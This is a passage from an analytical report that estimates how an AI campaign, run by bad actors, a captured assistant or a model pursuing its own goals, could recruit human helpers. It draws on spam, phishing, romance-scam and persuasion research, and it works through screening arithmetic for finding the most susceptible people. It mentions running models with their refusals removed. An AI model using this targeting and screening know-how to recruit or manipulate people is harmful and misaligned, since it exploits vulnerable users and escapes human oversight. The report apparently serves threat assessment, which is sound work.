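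The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will go on consuming little political news. If so, producing more political content would do little to increase the number of people who pay attention to it.

These arguments are mainly about mass opinion. They are weaker against a plan that needs only thirty helpers. Recruiting thirty people might take a few thousand conversations or a few million, depending on what the helpers are asked to do.

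### Messages to strangers

A campaign could avoid the cost of advertising by sending e-mails, which cost almost nothing. The classic measurement of what such messages achieve is now 18 years old. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers sending spam, and followed nearly half a billion e-mails. Some advertised an online pharmacy and others tried to spread malicious software. *Spamalytics* gives separate counts for the messages that arrived, those that got past spam filters, the visits to the advertised websites, and the resulting sales or infections. An assessor would ideally have such counts for every stage of the product formula.

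A Spiegel Online headline, listed under press coverage on the website of the internet research centre ICIR, put the yield at only one success per 12.5 million e-mails. At that rate, a billion e-mails would bring 80 successes. As with a response rate per letter, an assessor should not multiply this figure by a reply rate.

The number is too old to use for an AI campaign. The 2008 e-mails led to a website, whereas a model could write to each person individually and talk to anyone who answered. That would probably raise the yield, but better spam filters and greater suspicion could lower it. Still, the study shows that sending a huge number of messages at almost no cost does not guarantee many successes.

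AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, already send unsolicited requests. In September 2026, the news site Futurism reported that its newsroom had received more than a dozen e-mails over six weeks from agents on iLands, a network of user-created agents. The agents identified themselves as AI and tried to earn money, many by offering to write articles (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). One wrote that it was trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and had received no orders in 26 days.

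This is an anecdote about cold contact, and the agent's account of its own finances may not be true. Nobody can derive a response rate from it without knowing how many e-mails the agents sent and how many people paid. A newsroom is also an unusual recipient because it receives pitches all day.

### Assistants that people already use

Users of popular assistants open the conversation themselves, so the argument about attention, which assumes that the AI starts out as a stranger, doesn't fit these assistants. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, had 121 million daily users between them in March 2025. The figure is a year and a half old and has probably grown since, although people who use several chatbots may be counted more than once.

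To start 121 million conversations with the paid Meta advertisement, a campaign would have to show it to nearly 14 billion people, more than the population of the world. An assistant that raised a request with only one in a thousand of the 121 million users would have 121,000 conversations. If two people in 10,000 accepted, as in the earlier bell-curve example, and 30% of them followed through, it would gain about seven recruits. On the same assumptions, the campaign with 9,000 conversations had about half a recruit.

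The acceptance share is the least certain part of this calculation. People open an assistant for their own reasons, and an unexpected request could put them off. But they might trust a system they use every day more than one they have just encountered in a survey. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached, but tested only single conversations with a chatbot new to the participants.

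Access to a persuasive model does not give a campaign access to the model's users. Somebody who runs a copy of the model, or pays to use it in their own software, still has to find people to talk to. The existing users are available to the company that operates the assistant, to anyone who gains control of it, and potentially to the model itself if it pursued its own purpose across many conversations. Chen and colleagues raised the possibility of a takeover in their 2026 study, warning that malicious actors could exploit people's reliance on AI for political information. A LessWrong post, *AI company insiders can bias models for election*, argues that a captured company could already deploy a model that later spreads persuasive political disinformation. Neither source estimates how likely this is.

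Outsiders may also be able to buy some of this attention. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how AI companies have begun to follow social media in making money from it. OpenAI's search feature and its browser, Atlas, started a race to collect data on online behaviour for advertising. An advertiser who can place a message near a conversation has less influence than someone who controls what the assistant says, but does not have to persuade people to open a chatbot.

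An assistant's existing audience therefore removes most of the problem of reaching people for a small set of actors. It also exposes those actors to a very large number of people who could report an odd request.

### People who come forward

Some people look for tasks from AI agents themselves. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched the website RentAHuman in early 2026. AI agents can use it to search for, book and pay people to do things that require a body. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* lists tasks such as collecting packages, taking photographs and attending events, mostly at $25 to $70 an hour. Users create a profile and wait for an agent to contact them, or apply for a task an agent has advertised.

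The site claimed 539,000 registered workers on 20 February 2026, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), and the Romanian newspaper Adevărul later put the total above 600,000. But there was little work for them. The site's public data for 20 February contained 303 active listings, about one for every 1,800 registered workers. One listing can seek many people, and the homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties", which *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* interprets as the number of places for workers across all listings so far. Even on that count, there were about 45 registered workers for every place the site had ever offered.

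It is also unclear how much of the work came from AI. According to Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială „angajează” oameni pe o platformă dedicată*, which draws on reporting by Futurism, AI employers were almost absent at first. In one task the site promoted, an agent supposedly hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. Human operators supervised the whole process and passed on information from images and videos the agent could not interpret. The man said he still had not been paid two days after the work, although the system showed a completed payment. Qazinform reports that some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them, and that people, rather than AI agents, often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks.

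By the end of May there were more listings, but still few identifiable agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Those labelled as coming from an agent or bot were posted under only 20 displayed names, and the labels came from the requesters or the platform. In the 779 listings that remained after screening, requesters asked for some action in the physical world in 48.5% and for photographic proof in 37.1%. The demand for photographs suggests that many requesters did not assume the work would be done.

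Registration should therefore not count as acceptance in the product formula. Creating a profile commits nobody to a task, and the work is paid, so the sign-ups don't measure how persuasive an AI is. They do show that a very large number of people will make themselves available to an AI employer without a campaign approaching them first. Finding people to ask may be easy when the request looks like an ordinary errand. The 600,000 sign-ups are a much weaker guide for an openly risky request, because these people expected to deliver packages and take photographs.

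## How unevenly susceptibility is spread

The product formula applies one average acceptance share to everyone who enters a conversation. Volunteers on RentAHuman are presumably readier to run errands for an AI than people who have never looked at the site, and the people a campaign approaches directly will also differ from one another. These differences affect who accepts and what happens when the campaign approaches the same people again.

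### Two populations with the same average

In population A, each person would accept on 1% of occasions, depending on their mood, the timing or how the conversation went. In population B, 1% of people always accept and everyone else never does.

If a campaign contacts a million people chosen at random from either of these populations, once each, it can expect about 10,000 acceptances, with a standard deviation of about 100. These figures are the same for both because a randomly chosen person has a 1% chance of saying yes in each population. An assessor therefore cannot use the total to tell A from B.

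A second round would distinguish the two populations. If the first contact didn't change anyone's susceptibility, the campaign would again get about 10,000 acceptances from either population. Only about 100 of these would come from people who had accepted the first time in A, while all of them would in B. After two rounds, about 19,900 people in A would have accepted at least once, compared with 10,000 in B.

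### What a randomised experiment leaves open

Researchers studying persuasion usually test each participant once, either with the conversation or without it. They therefore can't observe its effect on an individual, and can only estimate a minimum and maximum for the number of people it persuaded.

In the Google DeepMind petition experiment, 33.6% of the control group and 40.3% of the treated group agreed to sign. The conversation may have moved 6.7% of people to agree and put nobody off. At the other extreme, it may have moved 40.3% to agree while putting off all 33.6% who would have agreed without it. The published shares are compatible with both possibilities and with everything in between. In general,

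treated share − control share ≤ share moved to act ≤ the smaller of the treated share and (1 − control share)

where the lower limit is zero if the difference is negative. The limits meet when nobody in the control group acts. Even then, the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would agree next time, which is the difference between A and B.

For opinions, the limits are even wider. The standard deviation of the individual effects can be as small as the difference between the standard deviations of the two groups' final ratings, or as large as their sum. If the final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points in the control group and 27 in the treated group, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 2 to 52 points.

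Rating each participant's opinion before and after the conversation helps show how susceptibility differs between people, but some people give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. The best evidence on these differences comes from observing the same people many times.

### What heavy-tailed can mean

Writers on persuasion sometimes call susceptibility heavy-tailed. In probability theory, a distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, so a few values can be enormously larger than the rest. Acceptance probabilities can't be distributed this way because they can't exceed 1. If the average is 1%, the most susceptible person is at most 100 times as susceptible as the average. The phrase must therefore have another meaning, and three are reasonable.

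One is that a few people account for most of the acceptances, as in population B. The term for this here is *concentrated susceptibility*.

Another is that an underlying quantity without an upper limit, such as willingness in the earlier bell-curve example, has a long tail. In that example, one person in 10,000 accepted a hard request after a neutral chat, and two did after a persuasive conversation. Willingness could instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, scaled to the same average and standard deviation. About 38 people in 10,000 would then accept the same request after a neutral chat, and about 44 after the persuasive conversation. A campaign would find far more people who accept, but most of them would have accepted if simply asked.

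The third possible meaning is that some recruits are more useful than others. If a plan depends on access to one building, an employee with a key may matter more than thousands of other recruits combined. Recruits can differ in usefulness even in population A, so usefulness needs a separate estimate.

### A model between the extremes

Real populations probably lie somewhere between A and B. The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe them, because it covers quantities between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. It has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, and the density of people with acceptance probability *p* is proportional to

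p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The average acceptance probability is a/(a + b). With the average fixed at 1%, the sum a + b determines the spread. The population approaches A as the sum grows and B as it shrinks towards zero. Someone who has accepted once will accept a second, identical request with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), provided the first contact did not change them.

Every population in the table has an average acceptance probability of 1%. The last two columns give the share of expected acceptances that comes from the most susceptible people.

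| Population | Chance that someone who accepted once accepts again | From the top 1% of people | From the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 2% | 5.5% | 33% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 10% | 22% | 80% |
| Beta, a = 0.01, b = 0.99 | 50.5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the population with a = 0.1, a tenth of the people account for four-fifths of the acceptances, and half of the people have an acceptance probability below 0.01%. Susceptibility is highly concentrated in this population, but hardly anyone accepts reliably. Even a person who has accepted once would refuse nine times out of ten.

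The beta distribution is a poor guide to very small groups. If population A also included one person in 100,000 who always accepts, its average would rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and an experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss the change. But a million people would include about ten who always accept, which is enough for some of the plans described earlier, and a smooth curve fitted to everyone else would not reveal them.

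### Evidence for even effects

Many theories of persuasion predict that a message will work well on some people and badly on others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this for political advertising in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, using 59 experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched one or two of 49 campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a control, and answered the same short survey afterward.

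On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in competitive and uncompetitive states, and for attacks and positive messages. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation across experiments of 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes.

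They conclude that the small averages do not conceal large effects, but they explicitly do not claim that everyone responds equally. That caution is justified, because when they also divided participants by party and type of state, the effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, three times the average effect. One of their four formal tests also rejected the idea that effects were equal. The differences were small in absolute terms because all the effects were small, but they could be substantial relative to the average.

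Later work on campaign advertising also reports small effects per person. Hewitt et al. (2024) found it difficult to predict which advertisements would persuade. Advertisements evidently differ in how persuasive they are, but this doesn't show how much viewers differ in susceptibility.

Conversations with AI show a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert human persuaders, dividing participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups. The models were significantly more persuasive in 45 of the groups, with leads of 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two characteristics, a participant's previous opinion and their knowledge of the issue, reliably changed the size of the lead.

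In the same study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, 16.5 points more than among those who talked to a human persuader. By the same reasoning as for the petition, at least 16.5% of these opponents would have ended up in favour after a conversation with a model but not after one with a human. The models' advantage in changing opinions on policy therefore extended beyond a tiny minority.

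Most of this evidence, however, compares groups, and similar groups can contain very different individuals. Suppose an advertisement always wins over the same 1% of people and never affects anyone else. If these people are spread evenly across parties and states, every group will show an effect of one percentage point, just as it would if everyone had a 1% chance of being won over. Comparing groups reveals concentrated susceptibility only if the susceptible people cluster in a group that the researchers have measured.

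### Evidence from people who click repeatedly

Many employers send staff simulated phishing e-mails, which are harmless imitations of messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Because the same people receive many of these e-mails, the records come closer than most persuasion experiments to measuring each person's acceptance probability. In *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs call people who repeatedly fall for phishing "repeat clickers".

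The evidence is usually presented as the share of phishing clicks made by a minority of users. This is misleading because clicks are rare, so a minority would make most of them even if everybody were equally susceptible. Matthew Canham and Clay Posey discussed their finding that a minority of users make most of the clicks in an episode of the podcast Cyber Ways about an earlier paper, *Phishing for Long Tails* (2021). *How to Successfully Manage Repeat Clickers*, a page from the security company Fortra, similarly reports that about 6% of 6,000 employees accounted for nearly 29% of failures. A more useful measure is how far the observed pattern differs from what luck would produce.

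*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) includes enough data to measure how unevenly susceptibility to phishing is spread. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight simulated phishing e-mails to each of 14,733 employees, who clicked on 5.67% of them. The table compares the results with what would be expected if every employee had the same 5.67% chance of clicking on each e-mail.

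| | If everyone were equally susceptible | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who clicked at least once | 37.3% | 32.1% |
| Employees who clicked at least twice | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| Share of all clicks made by those who clicked at least twice | 34% | 51% |

Fewer people clicked than the calculation predicts, and more clicked repeatedly, so the employees did differ in susceptibility. But luck alone would have given 7.2% of employees about a third of the clicks, which is close to Fortra's figure. We therefore can't conclude from Fortra's figure that employees differ without also knowing how many e-mails each received and how often people clicked.

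A beta distribution with *a* of about 0.9 and *b* of about 15 reproduces all the observed figures in the table. In a population with this distribution, the most susceptible tenth would make about a third of the clicks, and somebody who had clicked on one e-mail would have about an 11% chance of clicking on another. Such a population is much closer to population A than to B.

Even this overstates how much the employees themselves differed in susceptibility. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of them to see a warning above the suspicious e-mails. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the equally large groups that saw short and detailed warnings clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times, respectively. A rough calculation suggests that the warnings account for nearly a third of the variance between people in the fitted distribution.

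*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found more repetition among university staff, using data from 17 simulated campaigns that reached 19,341 people. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked. Either some people are consistently more susceptible, or clicking once makes a person more likely to click again. Every click also opened a page of security training, so any effect of clicking includes the effect of the training.

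Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically. Without adjusting for stable differences between people, they attribute 11.6 percentage points to the previous click. Their lowest credible estimate is 1.4 points and their highest is 7.1. Stable differences and other past behaviour explain 88% of the unadjusted effect on the low estimate and 39% on the high one. The researchers say that stable differences may account for 85–90%, which relies on the low estimate, although they treat the high one as their main result.

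Their data also suggest that susceptibility depends on the message. The estimated effect of a previous click was 4.1 points when the next e-mail used none of the same persuasive cues and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. A person who often accepts one kind of request may therefore be no more likely than others to accept a different kind, which a single susceptibility score per person would not show.

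Repeat victims of fraud would be more relevant in one respect, because they hand over money. But criminals may contact known victims more often, so a cluster of repeat victims could reflect unequal contact as well as unequal susceptibility. Simulated phishing avoids this problem when everyone receives the same number of e-mails, but a click takes only a moment and the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Phishing records are therefore better evidence about deceptive requests than about knowing or sustained help.

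### Evidence from chatbot users

The most striking reports of uneven influence come from people who use chatbots for long periods, but these reports are also the hardest to convert into acceptance probabilities.

Anthropic looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with its Claude models. Disempowerment here means that an assistant distorts a person's beliefs or values, or leads them to act against their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for it. The risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of interactions. Actual disempowerment was less common than the potential for it.

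These rates vary widely by subject, but they are shares of conversations rather than of people. An 8% rate could mean that 8% of users each had one such conversation, or that a much smaller group had many. The same person could also be at much greater risk when asking about a relationship than when asking about code.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described changes that the company had made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

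These shares correspond to 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people per million weekly users. The groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people more than once. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. If a detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false cases per million, more than the estimated 700 people with signs of psychosis or mania.

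A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people are counted every week. If they are, as in population B, heightened attachment affects 0.15% of users over a year. If different people are counted each week, as in population A, it affects up to 7.8%.

People also differ in how much they use chatbots. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. If heavy use is the cause, harm could be concentrated in a few people because they had more conversations, even if everyone were equally susceptible to each one.

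*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a widely discussed online post from 2025, describes something closer to recruitment. Its author looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. Some users believed they had awakened a distinct personality in their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They then posted its manifestos, built websites and forums for it, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to produce similar personalities in other people's chatbots. Some kept this up for months.

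These people did far more than change an opinion or sign a petition. But the search began with accounts that looked like cases, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. The post mentions 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If 1,000 of them had behaved this way, the rate would be one in 190,000, and if 10,000 had, it would be one in 19,000. The existence of such cases also doesn't prove that susceptibility is concentrated, because a population in which everyone had the same one-in-190,000 chance would also produce about 1,000 of them.

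It is also unclear how far the chatbots caused the behaviour. In the few transcripts the author found, users had often begun with a prompt that someone else had written to bring out such a personality, so they may have been looking for the experience. One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that if users believe a conscious being needs their help, their actions look more like misguided altruism. The author agreed that altruism played a part, but thought the chatbots had also encouraged an inflated sense of importance. People who act from altruism count towards an estimate of recruits just as those who act from vanity do, but only if they are responding to a request.

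The figures on users in crisis have the same two gaps. People in distress use chatbots, as they use telephones and search engines, so their presence among users doesn't show that the AI caused their distress. Showing that would require comparing them with similar people who didn't use it. The figures also don't show that a person who is in crisis, or attached to a chatbot, would do what it asked. Neither the OpenAI estimates nor the disempowerment rates come from a test in which a model made a request and researchers counted who complied, so the 0.15% with heightened attachment shouldn't be read as the share who would accept a request. Someone in a severe crisis might also be unable to carry out a task they had agreed to.

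### How both findings can be true

The evidence for even effects is compatible with the evidence for concentration, because the advertising experiments compare average effects between groups, while the phishing studies follow individuals. Individuals can have large and lasting differences in susceptibility even when the averages for political parties are almost the same.

The length of exposure also differs. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one or two extra advertisements during a presidential campaign. The users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had been talking to chatbots for weeks or months. If one long conversation makes another more likely, small initial differences between people could grow, and a single session in a paid survey would not reveal this.

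The same differences in willingness also produce more concentration when a request is harder. Suppose willingness again follows a bell curve, with a fifth of its variance coming from stable differences between people and the rest from changes between occasions. That split roughly reproduces the number of repeat clickers in the company that Lain and colleagues studied. The table shows what share of the total the most susceptible tenth of people would then contribute.

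| Share of people who accept the request | Share of acceptances from the most susceptible tenth |
|---|---|
| 40%, as in the petition experiment | 18% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71% |

The people are the same in all three rows. Nearly everyone has a fair chance of accepting an easy request, so the most susceptible tenth accounts for less than a fifth of acceptances. Most people would accept a very hard request only if they had a willing disposition and were having an unusual day.

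The percentages depend on the assumed fifth, which comes from clicks on fake e-mails. Stable traits could matter more or less when a request is risky. But the direction of the effect is the same for any bell curve in which people differ at all. An assessor who found that people of nearly every kind signed a petition should still expect acceptances of a dangerous request to come from a much narrower part of the population.

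## Screening: finding the few who are likely to agree

If only a narrow part of the population would accept a hard request, an AI trying to recruit people would do best to focus its conversations on that group. It can't see who would accept, so it has to guess from what it knows beforehand or learns early in an exchange. Screening is therefore a classification problem with the same arithmetic as testing for a rare disease.

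### Sorting a million people

The campaign keeps talking to the people a screen flags and drops the rest. The screen's *sensitivity* is the share of willing people (those who would accept) that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of everyone else that it flags. The most important number for the campaign is the share of flagged people who would accept, which also depends on how common willing people are.

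Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would accept, and that a screen has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Would accept | Would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 49,950 | 50,550 |
| Dropped | 400 | 949,050 | 949,450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,550 flagged people, 600 would accept, or 1.2%. That is twelve times the starting rate of 0.1%, but almost 99 in every 100 flagged people would still refuse. The campaign would also miss 40% of the people willing to accept, because the screening did not flag them.

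When willing people are rare, the gain is roughly the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 60/5, or 12. For half of the flagged people to accept, that ratio would have to be about 1,000, so a screen that caught 60% of the willing could wrongly flag only 0.06% of the others.

How much the screen helps depends on how many conversations the campaign can hold. With 9,000, as in the earlier worked example, the campaign would find about 9 willing people if it picked people at random and about 107 if it talked only to flagged people. With a million, it would find all 1,000 willing people by talking to everybody, but only 600 if it skipped the unflagged. It can avoid that loss by talking to the flagged people first and then the others.

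Screening adds a stage to the product formula. The assessor multiplies by the share of people flagged, then by the acceptance share among flagged people instead of the average for everyone.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

The best-known analysis of screening from the sender's side is about fraud. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers would mention Nigeria when many people already associated it with this kind of fraud. In one website's catalogue of scam e-mails, the supposed fortune was in Nigeria in 51% of the e-mails and elsewhere in West Africa in another 34%. The senders made up the rest of the story, so they could easily have named a different country.

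In Herley's explanation, sending the e-mail is almost free, but a person has to conduct a long correspondence with everyone who replies. The work spent on those who become suspicious and drop out earns nothing. An implausible opening drives off most of these people before they reply. It also drives off some who would have paid, but the sender can still make more money overall.

In a made-up example, 100 out of a million recipients would pay if they got into a correspondence. Each of them would bring the sender $2,000 after costs, and each failed correspondence would cost the sender $20.

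| | Plausible opening | Implausible opening |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 90 | 50 |
| Replies from people who would drop out | 20,000 | 500 |
| Result if a failure costs $20 | −$220,000 | +$90,000 |
| Result if a failure costs 2 cents | +$179,600 | +$99,990 |

At $20 a failure, the opening that finds more victims loses money. The general formula is

return = people × [*d* × sensitivity × *G* − (1 − *d*) × false-positive rate × *C*]

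where *d* is the share of people who would pay, *G* is the net gain from each of them and *C* is the cost of a failure. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

When pursuing everyone is unprofitable, the sender has to be selective, and more so when willing people are rarer. In one of Herley's examples, one success gains as much as nine failures lose, and the sender can tell a willing person from an unwilling one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If 10% of people are willing, the most profitable threshold selects 81.8% of the willing and 18.2% of the rest. If 1% are willing, it selects only 34.0% of the willing and 1.3% of the rest. The tenfold drop in willing people therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. When willing people are much rarer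 still, another tenfold drop can cut the number of victims by a factor of a thousand.

Herley had no data on what scammers earn. The e-mails fit his explanation, but they would look the same if senders were just copying a story that had worked for someone else. The model also divides people into those who always pay and those who never do, as in population B from the discussion of susceptibility.

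### When a conversation costs cents

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that language models would overturn this calculation, because the labour after the first reply had been the limit on scams. They also expected a subtler, more flexible scammer to find more people willing to believe it. In Herley's terms, reducing the labour lowers *C* and finding more believers raises *d*, and both make it worth pursuing less promising people.

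The last row of the table shows the effect of the first change. When each failure costs 2 cents, the plausible opening earns almost twice as much as the implausible one. They earn the same amount when each failure costs about $4.10.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire, of the security company F-Secure, had ten models play the seller in a common online marketplace scam, each with a copy of itself as the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each for both sides. The simulated buyers were instructed to want the item, so their payment rate doesn't show how often people would pay. The cost is for short conversations, since the typical successful one ended by the third turn.

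Longer relationships take more labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams. Workers in these scams, many of them trafficked, talk to a victim for weeks or months before asking for money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on these conversations, and operators dropped unpromising targets early to save labour. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but none described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said that coerced labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. That may not last, because language models, unlike humans, get cheaper over time, as *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on software attacks, points out.

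The next table shows how the most profitable threshold changes as conversations get cheaper. It assumes that a million people are available to talk and that 1,000 of them are willing. The screen scores everyone, and the scores of willing and unwilling people follow two overlapping bell curves, spaced so that one threshold gives the 60% and 5% used above.

| Value of one acceptance, in units of the cost of a failed conversation | Willing people flagged | Others flagged | Conversations | Acceptances |
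|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.04% | 440 | 70 |
| 100 | 40% | 1.5% | 15,700 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 17% | 172,000 | 829 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 60% | 605,000 | 985 |

If the cost of a conversation falls by a factor of 1,000 and the value of an acceptance stays the same, the campaign moves from the top row to the bottom row. It then holds about 1,400 times as many conversations but gets only 14 times as many acceptances. The most promising people were already worth approaching at the old cost, so most of the extra conversations are with people who refuse.

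This calculation assumes that each additional acceptance is worth as much as the last, which is reasonable for fraud but not for a plan that needs only thirty helpers. If 30% of those who accept follow through, such a plan needs 100 acceptances. That would take about 100,000 conversations without a screen, or about 8,400 with the fixed screen from the first example. If scores follow the bell curves, a much stricter threshold would reduce the number to about 835. The last figure is unreliable because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the assumed shape. But it shows that strict screening may be worthwhile for a small plan even when conversations cost almost nothing.

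### The costs that remain

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that attacks on a large population need either costs that stay manageable as the number of targets grows or an efficient way of finding viable targets. Cheap models do much to meet the first condition, but only for the cost of the conversations.

A campaign still needs people to reply. At the 0.9% reply rate from the earlier worked example, it would have to contact about 67 million people to get the 605,000 conversations in the bottom row of the threshold table.

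Accounts cost money too. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations often set up profiles with purchased identities at $70 to $100 each. If a platform removed a $70 account after 100 conversations, the account would add 70 cents to the cost of each conversation, about 46 times what the conversation itself cost in Squire's experiment. Squire also points out that a working scam needs a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

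Of the ten models that Squire tested, one refused all 120 conversations and another stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120. Anyone who runs a model with its refusals removed avoids this obstacle.

Each extra person approached can also report the campaign. A false positive that costs 1.5 cents in computing could still badly damage the campaign if the person alerts a platform. An assessor who sets *C* to the price of the computing alone will therefore overestimate how many people a cautious campaign would approach.

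Defenders can deliberately add false positives. Herley proposed this in 2012 because fake targets lower the share of apparent prospects who would pay. His model predicts a large effect when that share is already small. Back then, people wasted scammers' time by hand. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that uses language models to keep scammers talking automatically.

But this defence is weaker against an automated campaign, because each conversation is cheap. In the first example, adding 50,550 decoys that all passed the screen would halve the share of flagged people who accept, to 0.6%. At 1.5 cents a conversation, the decoys would cost the campaign only about $760. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) therefore proposes decoys that make the scammer's model do more computing, though it acknowledges that an operator could end any conversation whose expected return no longer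 justifies the cost. Decoys may be more useful for what they reveal about a campaign. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models how long they keep producing intelligence once attackers adapt.

### Choosing people and tailoring messages

Political campaigners use the word "microtargeting" for both choosing whom to approach and adapting the message to the person. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for instance, includes both in a single definition. Nearly all the experiments are about adapting the message.

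Early results on tailoring messages were mixed. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) summarises several of them. A 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues found that messages matched to a few demographic characteristics were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models given their opponent's demographics were about 80% more persuasive.

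The larger test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no such gain. The researchers gave GPT-4 personal data about participants and had it write messages on four political issues. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than untailored ones. Critics warned against reading too much into this, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and expected later experiments to find an advantage for tailoring.

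Later work has found that tailoring messages gives a small advantage or none. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the AISI study of 707 political positions found that tailoring added less than half a point. Advertisements matched to personality have done somewhat better. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found them more effective than unmatched ones. Much of the same team later found, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), that warning people a message was targeted did not remove this advantage.

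These experiments assign similar people to a tailored or a generic message and compare the results, so they measure how much the message matters for a given group. Selection depends on how much people differ in their response to the same message, so knowing about people could still help a campaign even if tailoring adds little.

Selecting whom to contact can raise acceptance even when tailoring the message doesn't, and vice versa. Suppose 1% of people accept whatever the wording and the rest never do. Tailoring then gains nothing, but perfect selection raises the acceptance share among the people contacted from 1% to 100%. If instead everyone has the same 1% chance of accepting and tailoring makes any message 70% more effective, tailoring raises the share to 1.7% and selection gains nothing.

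Fewer studies have tested selection itself. In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) simulated an election in which targeted campaigns gained by approaching voters who already liked the candidate. The simulated voters behave as programmed, so this shows how selection could work but not how well it works on people. The AISI petition experiments are more direct evidence, because the conversations raised signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. A campaign that knew who those people were could have obtained more signatures from the same number of conversations without changing their content.

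### How much selection could gain

The maximum gain from screening depends on how concentrated susceptibility is. In population A, everyone accepts 1% of the time, so picking people in advance doesn't help. In population B, a perfect screen raises the acceptance rate a hundredfold.

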